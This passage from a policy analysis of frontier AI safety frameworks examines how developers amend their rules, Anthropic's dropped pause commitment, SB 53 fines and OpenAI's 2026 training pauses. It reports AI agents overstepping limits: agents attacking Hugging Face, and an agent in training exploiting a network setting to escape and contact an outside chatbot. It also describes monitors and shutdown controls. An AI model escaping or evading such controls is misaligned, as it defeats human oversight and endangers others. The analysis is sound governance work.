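| SB 53 | The public, within 30 days of a material modification | Required for material modifications | At least once a year | Not required |
| RAISE Act | Appears to match SB 53 | Appears to match SB 53 | Appears to match SB 53 | Apparently not required |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office, within five business days of confirmation | Required for every update | At least every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds for concern | Not required |
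| OpenAI's section 7 | The public, within 30 days of a material update | Required for material updates | At least every 12 months | Not required |

All four sets of rules therefore seem to allow a developer to change its framework first and tell the public later. Suppose a developer weakens a safeguard on 1 March, releases a model under the new text on 5 March, and publishes the text and its reasons on 31 March. The developer would meet California's deadline, but its customers would use the model for 26 days before they could learn of the change. In Europe the regulator would hear about the change by about 8 March, much sooner but still after the release.

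The word "material" also leaves room for judgment. Google DeepMind replaced a fixed baseline with "historical rates" in its threshold for AI research, and a company could sincerely describe a change like that as a clarification. If a developer decides that a change isn't material, neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's section 7 requires it to give reasons. The European rule avoids this problem by requiring a change log for every update.

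OpenAI has two documents, which creates another gap. It designates the Frontier Governance Framework as the framework SB 53 requires, so the 30-day rule probably doesn't apply to the older Preparedness Framework. Yet the Preparedness Framework contains the duty to halt development of a model at the Critical level. OpenAI could probably amend that duty without being legally required to explain why, unless the amendment also changed what the Frontier Governance Framework describes.

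A yearly review adds little for a developer that already changes its text more often. Anthropic went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 of its policy in 134 days, and xAI published four texts in about 16 months. A yearly review would matter more for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which has apparently not changed since April 2025. A scheduled review is useful because it makes a company look at rules it has no commercial reason to revisit, such as a test that no new model registers on, or a safeguard that attackers have learned to bypass.

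### Sixty days against a seven-week lead

A useful notice period has to be long enough to remove the benefit of changing a rule for a particular launch. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ranks models in a Capabilities Index that combines results from many tests. If the median time a model stays at the top of that index is seven weeks, a 60-day notice period would last 11 days longer.

Suppose a company has a model that will take first place, and on the planned launch day it announces that it wants to drop a filter its framework requires. It can release the model immediately with the filter on, but in at least half of such cases another model will overtake it before the company can switch the filter off. It could instead hold the model back for 60 days, but by then the model may no longer be good enough to take first place. Either way, the amendment does little for this launch, so the company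 has less reason to make it under pressure.

If a company held the lead for the median 49 days, it could use the weaker rule for the last 19 days under a 30-day notice period, or the last 35 under a 14-day one. Sixty days is close to the shortest round number that outlasts the median. But half of all leads last at least 49 days, and a company that expected to stay ahead for six months might gladly wait two months. Users also don't all switch when a model loses first place, so the index measures only part of what a company gains from a release.

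A 60-day notice period would also delay a company that wants to release a dangerous model without a filter because a competitor has done so. By the end of the 60 days, the competitor may have added a filter or lost its lead, and the company would have less commercial reason to follow. The danger from the competitor's model might remain, especially if anyone can download the weights, but the company would have had two months to check whether its own unfiltered model would really add so little to that danger.

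### The case for changing a rule quickly

Delaying changes to a framework keeps bad rules in force as well as good ones. Companies are still learning how to write these rules, and some of the rules will turn out to be wrong. If a framework requires a particular piece of software to guard the model's weights, and researchers discover that attackers can use that software to get in, sixty more days of compliance would leave the weights exposed. A faulty filter that stays in place might block hospital staff from asking about an outbreak.

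Long notice periods would also be awkward for a company that revises its framework often. Anthropic's four revisions between versions 3.0 and 3.4 came about 34 days apart on average. If each had needed 60 days' notice, nearly two amendments would have been pending at any time, and readers would have had to work out which text applied to which model. A company could bundle its changes into two or three revisions a year, but it would still need to make urgent corrections sooner.

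The usual reply is that only changes that weaken the rules should have to wait. A company could then still tighten a rule overnight, as OpenAI did with its monitoring in August. This fits the risks reasonably well, because a rule that is too strict mostly wastes time and money until the company reverses it, while one that is too weak may let someone steal the model or use it in an attack before the mistake is found.

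But the reply depends on what counts as weakening. Google DeepMind described its version 3.0 definitions as sharper, while SaferAI lowered its scores for several of them, and both may have been sincere. A company that classifies its own amendments will be tempted to call each one a clarification. Many revisions also weaken some commitments while strengthening others. For example, xAI's August 2025 text weakened its promises on emergencies but set two pass marks that the draft had left open.

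A drafter can define a weakening change as one that would permit anything the old text forbade. Lowering the threshold for safeguards from 60% to 50% permits nothing new, so it could take effect immediately. Switching to a different test might let through a model that would have reached the threshold on the old one, so the company would have to wait even if it believed the new test was stricter. This definition classifies some improvements as weakening, but the company can get most of their benefit during the notice period by running both tests and applying the safeguards if the model reaches either threshold.

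Sometimes a company can't follow both the old text and the new one. The old text might require it to keep records of users' conversations for a year, while the new one requires it to delete them after a month to protect privacy. An outside reviewer is better placed than the company to decide whether the change may take effect early. The reviewer needs to read only the two texts and the reasons for the change, which is much less work than judging an exception or working inside the company for months. The amendment should wait unless the reviewer confirms that it permits nothing new.

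Cases like the software with the security flaw need an emergency route for amendments. If this route covered any "urgent" change, every launch would qualify, so a drafter should limit it to cases where keeping the old rule would endanger lives or expose the weights. Losing customers to a rival would not count. An emergency amendment could also expire when the ordinary notice period would have ended, so the company would have to propose any permanent version through the normal notice and comment process.

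### Where the proposals are thin

Proposals for amending company frameworks are less developed than those for testing models or reviewing compliance. Stelling and colleagues argue for change logs that record the reasons for each revision. Alaga and colleagues at GovAI want independent experts to review a framework whenever the company changes it. This is similar to a comment period but sets no minimum time.

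Americans for Responsible Innovation goes furthest on expiry, but its proposal concerns a federal regime. The proposal would permanently ban any change that shrinks the public's margin of safety, which is much stricter than requiring notice. Two of its sunset clauses end restrictions. One limits emergency halts to 72 hours, which protects companies from hasty government action. The other ends the whole regime after nine years, which forces Congress to reconsider it but would also remove the federal minimum if Congress were deadlocked, as it was over the weapons ban.

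It is still unclear how long a developer's notice period should be, which changes should wait, and who should classify them. The 60-day figure is based on an argument about how long commercial leads last, not on experience with any AI company. Government sunset laws provide some evidence about expiry and renewal, but companies differ from legislatures in the ways that matter most. A developer could add a lot to the evidence by trying a notice period for a year and publishing how often it had wanted to change a rule faster.

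### The last sentence of the sample clause

The invented clause on biological weapons ended with "We may update this policy as needed." A stricter version could read as follows.

> The company will publish the full text of any change, its reasons and a list of every deleted or altered duty at least 60 days before the change takes effect. It will accept comments for the first 30 days and publish its replies before the notice period ends. A change may take effect at once if the outside reviewer confirms that it permits nothing the old text forbade. A model whose final training run began before the company published the change stays under the old text, except where the new text is stricter. If keeping a rule would endanger lives or expose a model's weights, the reviewer may let a change take effect at once, for no more than 60 days. The company will publish a review of this framework every 12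 months, and all duties remain in force if a review is late. These rules also apply to changes to this paragraph.

The last sentence is easy to forget, but without it the company could delete the paragraph and raise its threshold the next day. The sentence about late reviews prevents the text from expiring by accident when a scheduled review is late.

Under this paragraph, the company whose model scored 66% could still propose a threshold of 80%. It would have to publish the proposal with reasons, and outsiders could ask why the old threshold was now too low. The new threshold would take effect after 60 days but would not apply to this model, because its final training run had already begun. To release the model without the required safeguards, the company would have to persuade the reviewer to grant an exception. The company could also fix the security software on the day it discovered the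 flaw.

A developer could reasonably dislike some effects of the paragraph. If the company announces the deletion of a duty 60 days in advance, attackers may learn when a safeguard will disappear, and competitors may learn something about the company's plans. The company could give sensitive details to the reviewer alone, as long as the public could still see which duty would change. It would also have to maintain separate versions of the framework for models trained before and after an amendment. A company in serious financial trouble might ignore the paragraph altogether. In California, that would arguably violate the company's duty under SB 53 to comply with its own framework, if the paragraph was in the document that the law covers.

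### Adoption by developer

None of the eight developers appears to promise a minimum notice period before it weakens its framework. Anthropic has come closest, with version 2.2 of its policy. That version required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It also committed Anthropic to updating the public text before changes took effect and recording them in a change log. It set no minimum interval, so Anthropic could have complied by publishing the new text a day before it took effect.

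OpenAI makes the most definite promise about when it will explain a change, though the explanation can come a month after the change. The entries for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 rest on their 2025 texts and are less certain. The xAI entry is also less certain. Google DeepMind's entry describes version 3.0, which the company has since replaced.

| Developer | Text and date | Rules on changing or reviewing the text | What it leaves open |
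|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 2.2, May 2025 (version 3.4 has been in force since 8 July 2026) | Board approval after consulting the trust; publication before changes take effect; change log | How long before; which text applies to models in training |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026; Preparedness Framework version 2, 15 April 2025 | Reasons for material updates within 30 days; assessment at least every 12 months, both under the newer document | What counts as material; when the rewritten Preparedness Framework will appear |
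| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0, 22 September 2025 (version 3.1 has been in force since 17 April 2026) | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates | Which bodies; probably any notice |
| Meta | Text scored in the 2025 study | Will update the framework in light of how deployed models behave | Probably any notice |
| xAI | 30 June 2026 | Probably no firm rule beyond what the law requires | Probably any notice |
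| Microsoft | Text scored in the 2025 study | Reviews every six months | Probably any notice |
| Amazon | Text scored in the 2025 study | Provides for revision | Probably any notice |
| G42 | Text scored in the 2025 study | Provides for revision; yearly external audit of compliance | Probably any notice |

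## Why developers drop strict commitments or decline to write them

Anthropic published the first safety framework, and in 2026 it gave up the framework's strictest promise. It explained its reasons at length, so the rewrite is the best available evidence of why a developer would retreat from strict commitments. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February, leaves out the sentence that had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

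### What Anthropic removed and what it kept

Williams and Freund compared the old and new texts in a post for GovAI's blog and found that Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends to the whole industry.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 | Status now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | No such promise | Dropped |
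| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections, such as filters, access controls and security | At least the same protections | Unconditional promise |
| Theft of model weights by states | A higher security standard for more capable models | Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND | Recommendation to the industry |
| Automated AI research | An "affirmative case" that the risks are acceptable | A "strong argument" that catastrophe won't become much likelier | Recommendation to the industry, plus a promise to pursue related goals |
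| Sabotage by a model | Not a separate category | An account of the model's abilities and of how Anthropic monitors it | Unconditional promise |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Included | Not included, with no explanation | Dropped |

Anthropic's new policy weakens the default for future safeguards, though it did not lower any safeguard already in place. Anthropic previously committed to strict future safeguards and needed a reason to relax them, but the commitment was never fully unconditional because it could reduce its safeguards if rivals lacked similar ones. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards and leaves the strict ones as recommendations, with Anthropic adopting stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

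Anthropic also stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead of its current models, a practice it considers "overly rigid". This weakened its commitments less than it might seem, because it had never clearly defined the standards for the higher level. A bigger gap, which Williams and Freund mention only in a footnote, is that nobody knows whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet even the commitments it retained.

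Anthropic has replaced some of its old promises with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals. It calls them "ambitious but achievable" but not hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to become as good at finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and stated "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It reported finishing on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system's results with the outsiders' results.

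That goal had a deadline and a way to measure success, so outsiders could track it more easily than many of the firm promises in other frameworks. But Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded, and meeting the goal probably didn't require delaying a product. The roadmap hasn't yet shown what the company would do if a goal conflicted with a launch.

None of the later versions appears to have restored the pause commitment. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to two capability thresholds, the dates that Risk Reports cover, redactions, and governance and review, but none to do with pausing.

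### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic describes a collective action problem, a situation in which everyone would be safer if all developers were careful, but each loses out by being careful alone. Its case rests on four claims:

- The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do.
- If Anthropic stopped to build safeguards and the others didn't, less responsible developers would take the lead.
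- Anthropic would then lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit".
- Thresholds that trigger very costly safeguards or a pause discourage a company from admitting that its model has reached them.

One developer's pause can reduce the total risk, even though that risk depends on every developer. Suppose five developers each create a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, for a total of about 5%. If one stops, the total falls to about 4%, unless its absence makes the others more dangerous. The pause does net harm only if the average risk from the remaining four rises above 1.25%. To argue that pausing alone would increase the risk, Anthropic therefore has to show that falling behind would make its rivals more than a quarter more dangerous, for example because they would no longer copy its safeguards or benefit from its research. These figures are invented, and nobody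 has good estimates of the real ones.

How much ground a company loses depends on how long it has to stop. A two-week pause to repair a testing system is unlikely to change who leads the industry. A pause until a company can protect its weights from the most capable states could last years. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, claims that RAND's Security Level 5 isn't currently possible. If he is right, a rule requiring it would halt the company indefinitely. This is a good reason not to promise that safeguard unilaterally, but a much weaker reason to drop the promise to pause for safeguards that a company could build in a month.

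The claim about safety research is the hardest to check, because Anthropic is judging its own value to the world. Any developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals could reason the same way, and all of them could then continue development. The claim has some basis, because some safety research needs access to the most capable models. But it would be more convincing if someone without a stake in Anthropic's success had assessed it.

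The concern about thresholds with burdensome consequences would exist even without rivals, and a registered test would have eased it. Anthropic instead reduced those consequences, which makes it easier to be honest about whether a model has reached a threshold but also removes much of the reason for having one.

If pausing alone is self-defeating, the obvious remedy is a rule that binds every developer. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation, and that its efforts seemed to fall short of this. Anthropic has since taken up the subject more directly. In its October roadmap, it plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, and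 supports four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors. A company gives up little by supporting regulation until legislators propose a rule that would delay its next model.

### Karnofsky's case and the broken promise

Karnofsky presents the rewrite mainly as a correction of design flaws. He always thought of the first policy as an early version and expected large changes, since nobody had managed AI risks this way before. He acknowledges that moving away from an implied promise to pause is "the biggest change of RSP v3". He also accepts that many people believed Anthropic had bound itself so that it could not back out later, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

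Before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky argued in the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 paper on if-then commitments that voluntary promises were meant to lead to laws. A few companies would show that conditional pauses were practical, people with different views of the risk would agree on them, and governments would make them mandatory. The paper also suggested escape clauses for cases in which a developer outside the system was close to building a more capable model. Karnofsky now thinks that political support for slowing AI down has fallen well short of what he hoped, and that demanding too much too early can backfire.

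Anthropic wrote of its earlier policy that "some parts of this theory of change have played out as we hoped ..." according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The policy had helped Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections in place, and legislators and other developers had adopted the idea of a framework. But it had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology, and governments had moved slowly.

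The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promises, but he maintains that it "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon". In his view, withdrawing a promise harms a company even if it has a strong reason, and even if the promise was never a hard commitment. He expects the change to make it harder for developers to trust one another and for governments to trust them.

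One person who replied to Karnofsky recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had told them that the policy bound the company to the mast. Another had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the link between danger and pausing, and said that people had based career decisions on it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had relied on it. Some critics also noted that Anthropic's leaders stand to gain enormously when the company sells shares to the public. That is a reason to have someone else check the case for continuing, though it doesn't refute that case.

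Both sides can cite Anthropic's old policy. Its sentence about not training or deploying dangerous models reads like an unconditional promise, and few readers would have guessed that a footnote qualified it. The footnote covered only the case of careless rivals, so Anthropic needed the power to amend its policy if it changed its mind about pausing more generally. One critic argued that a developer has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. By that standard, no published framework contains a commitment, since developers can revise all of them. A promise that is hard to amend could still have given the people who relied on it more warning.

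People also disagree about whether a company has to accept the existing level of political support. One critic wanted Anthropic's leaders to tell the public that a pause was possible and desirable, arguing that frontier developers help determine what politicians consider realistic. Karnofsky's defenders replied that the new policy tries to change the politics by publishing the risks and describing the safeguards that the whole industry would need. The policy lets Anthropic warn that the industry is becoming too dangerous without having to stop. This makes a warning more likely but less persuasive, because pausing would show that the company believed it.

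### Three options, and a fourth

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first and became more positive as they studied it. They see three courses that Anthropic could have taken:

- It could have kept the promise and actually paused when its safeguards were inadequate. By its own account, it would then have fallen behind.
- It could have kept the promise and used the footnote to proceed anyway. It would then have been tempted to understate the risk.
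- It could drop the promise, say so openly and publish more about its risks and plans.

They prefer the last of these, as long as Anthropic carries out the new policy well and other companies don't use it as an excuse. They admit they were less worried than others about losing the promise because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

Anthropic could have narrowed the old promise instead of dropping it, and this comparison is fair only if that option is ignored. It could have kept the duty to pause when it lacked safeguards it knew how to build, and dropped the duty only for safeguards against the most capable states. Or it could have kept the footnote but required an outsider to confirm that a rival had met the footnote's conditions. Either change would have addressed much of the collective action problem and kept a rule that could stop a release.

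Williams and Freund's concern that other companies would copy Anthropic's retreat is reasonable, but Anthropic wasn't the first to make its safeguards depend on competitors. Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that it might leave out safeguards that others had not adopted, and OpenAI added its clause on less careful rivals two months later. Competition was probably already pushing companies to add such conditions. Anthropic's change matters partly because companies that modelled their frameworks on its policy can now point out that even Anthropic found the promise unrealistic.

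### Promises that cost little

A developer that won't promise to pause while its rivals continue could still accept duties that hardly slow it down. Williams and Freund suggest requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability, and committing a minimum of staff or money to the goals in the roadmap. A company can keep these promises whatever its rivals do, so the collective action problem doesn't justify refusing them.

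Requiring board approval would add a meeting to the release process. It would stop a release only if the directors were willing to refuse, but it would prevent an executive from releasing a dangerous model without telling them and would record who agreed to what. Although otherwise sceptical of version 3.0, thezvi considers the points at which executives, the board and the trust can block a big advance to be among its most important parts.

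A staffing minimum would protect safety work that companies may cut when they are in a hurry. If a company promised that at least 10% of its researchers would work on safeguards, management couldn't move them all to the next product when a rival took the lead. Someone could check the promise against employment records, but management might relabel product work as safety research, so the text would need to list the teams that count. Even if the company kept the promise, it could release a model before those researchers had finished their work.

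Conditional promises can require more. Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and can adopt them at similar cost. Suppose three developers' filters stop 95%, 90% and 80% of dangerous requests. If all three had made this promise, had good evidence about one another's filters and faced similar costs, the weaker two would rise to about 95%. None would have to go higher, because the promise only requires developers to match their competitors. It also doesn't require safeguards that no developer has yet, which probably include reliable protection against the most capable states.

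A company could release a model that helps novices make a biological weapon, with a filter it knows to be weak, and still keep all but one of the promises discussed here. The board could approve the release, the safety staff could be at full strength, and a promise to match rivals' safeguards would require nothing if their filters were equally weak. The exception is the unconditional promise to keep ASL-3 protections, which would require the company to fix the filter first. Keeping that promise looks cheap because Anthropic has already built the protections, but it could become expensive if customers started leaving for a rival without a filter.

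A conditional promise could also restore the duty to pause. An invented clause might read as follows:

> The company will not release a model that has reached a threshold in this framework until the safeguards in Annex A are in operation. This duty applies while at least two of its three closest competitors, as ranked on a named public index, have published the same duty.

The clause would not restrict a developer until two competitors joined, but after that it could delay a major release. A developer that says it would pause if its rivals did has little reason not to publish the clause, so a refusal would suggest that it might not mean what it says. However, a developer outside the group could take the lead, and members would need some way to check on one another. Lawyers would also have to consider whether competition law allows rivals to coordinate their releases this way.

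### When breaking a promise can bring a fine

Besides competition, SB 53's fines of up to $1 million per violation give developers a reason to promise less, because the more precisely a developer writes its framework, the easier it is for the state to prove a violation.

Anthropic's three-day delay in testing in 2024 came before SB 53, but a similar delay today could violate the law if the deadline were in a framework it covers. A company that had promised to test its models "regularly" would have no deadline to miss. If a framework sets 40 dated duties a year and the company misses one in 20, it risks two fines totaling up to $2 million. That is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so the company's lawyers would probably worry more about an official record that it had broken its own safety rules, which other plaintiffs could cite.

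Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a separate document for its statutory obligations, which it calls its Frontier Compliance Framework. A company might divide its promises this way to avoid being fined for breaking the more ambitious ones, or because a regulator and a research team need different documents.

OpenAI's texts give some support to both explanations. The Frontier Governance Framework is stricter in places than the Preparedness Framework. It has a lower bar for severe harm, covers harmful manipulation and has no exception for cases where rivals are less careful. Its main rule is that OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless further safeguards sufficiently reduce that risk. OpenAI also has ordinary reasons for keeping this document separate. The laws use computing power thresholds that the Preparedness Framework doesn't use, and OpenAI's Irish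 subsidiary is responsible for compliance in Europe.

But the legal document doesn't contain the duty to halt development of a model at the Critical level. It mostly covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers models used inside the company only in some cases, in connection with their evading oversight. It describes three tiers of dangerous ability for each of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but doesn't attach specific safeguards to any tier. For harmful manipulation, it sets no tiers and calls the approach "exploratory". OpenAI could have included the duty to halt but chose not to. It may have wanted to limit its exposure, or it may have simply written down what the law asked for.

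Whatever the motive, the fine under SB 53 probably doesn't cover the promise that matters most in an emergency. The fine is a less likely explanation for Anthropic's rewrite. Anthropic probably already had a separate compliance framework when it dropped its pause commitment, so the commitment would have carried little risk of a fine. Its stated reasons were about competition and incentives.

Legislators could respond by treating every published safety promise as part of the framework, but companies might then publish fewer promises. Legislators could instead waive the fine for a company that reports a minor breach within, say, 30 days and corrects it. A developer could then set exact deadlines without fearing that a three-day delay would end in court. The waiver would have to exclude serious breaches, such as releasing a dangerous model without its safeguards. Otherwise, a company could plan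 to break the rule and report the breach afterwards.

A separate document may also protect companies less than they hope. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that its promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices at issue, which could cost it far more than SB 53's fines. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law.

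OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If the claim of deception succeeds, developers will have to worry about promises they make in any document, including blog posts. Some would take more care to keep their promises, and others would make fewer.

### Whether OpenAI had to pause

OpenAI paused work several times in 2026 and held back a finished model, which seems to contradict the argument that a leading developer would lose too much by stopping. These decisions are evidence for strict frameworks only if OpenAI's framework required them.

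On 18 August OpenAI cited the attack on Hugging Face and the early signs about Astra as its reasons for slowing down. Stopping the Astra work that did not meet the new security standard was a natural way to fulfil the framework's duty to add safeguards when a model is approaching Critical.

The rest of the August pause went further than the text required. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a two-week stop to reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI had also suspended research in which a model could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet, then assessed tasks individually before restarting them. Meeting the new standards caused significant costs and delays. Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI had not yet classified any model as Critical, so it had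 acknowledged no duty to halt, and most of this pause seems to have been leadership's choice.

The next pause followed another escape. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of protection. By then it had classified Astra as Critical, and the framework requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risks of such a model during development. The escape is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI had done so, at least if the model involved was at that level. The framework therefore gave OpenAI grounds to pause, but it has no rule requiring a halt after an incident or setting the conditions for restarting, so leadership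 decided how much to stop and for how long.

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is the least clear, because OpenAI has publicly cited only its safety standards in general, not a particular clause. If the model had reached the High or Critical threshold and its safeguards were too weak, the framework prohibited the release. If the concern was that the model might act against instructions, the framework gives less guidance. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as "research categories". These don't yet meet its criteria for the categories with thresholds, and it is still developing threat models and tests for them.

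These pauses weaken the claim that a developer that stops alone will always lose its lead to a competitor. OpenAI stopped important work for 11 days in one case and two weeks in another, and continued to develop frontier models afterwards. The pauses are weak evidence about the effects of stopping for a year or more, which is what Anthropic feared. They also support part of Anthropic's view, since OpenAI showed caution that no written rule required. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure, after its agents had attacked another company and then escaped again. A written duty to pause matters most when only the company knows about a worrying test result and its leaders face no scandal that would give them a reason to stop.

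### What the November reviews promise

On 18 November OpenAI described three stages in the life of a model. In research, the company trains and tests the model in isolation. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment the public gets access. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

The review before internal use fills a gap, because the Preparedness Framework's requirements for a model at the High level focus on release outside the company. A model in internal use can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so it can do damage before any customer sees it. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour, before using it internally.

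OpenAI's wording is firm about whether a review takes place and loose about nearly everything else. The company evaluates whether the protections are "sufficient" but gives no score or other standard for passing. Its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so they may also not be. Like the 30-minute rule for alerts, the reviews are in a blog post and not in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could still add them to the framework it is preparing for training safety cases. One sentence would make them much stronger:

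> A model stays at its current stage until the Safety Advisory Group records in writing that the model meets the Annex B criteria for the next stage.

The company would still need to write the criteria, and leadership would have to give up its power to override the group on this point.

OpenAI has also built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That limit is useful, but it doesn't cover the time before someone gives the order. On 20 September the monitoring system detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. If this alert was serious enough for the 30-minute rule, the teams missed that target by a wide margin.

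A company can also deliver less than its chief executive publicly pledged. On 16 November, two months after Sam Altman's pledge on embedded evaluators, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. The assessors get access to some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which is less demanding than Altman's pledge, and did not mention the pledge.
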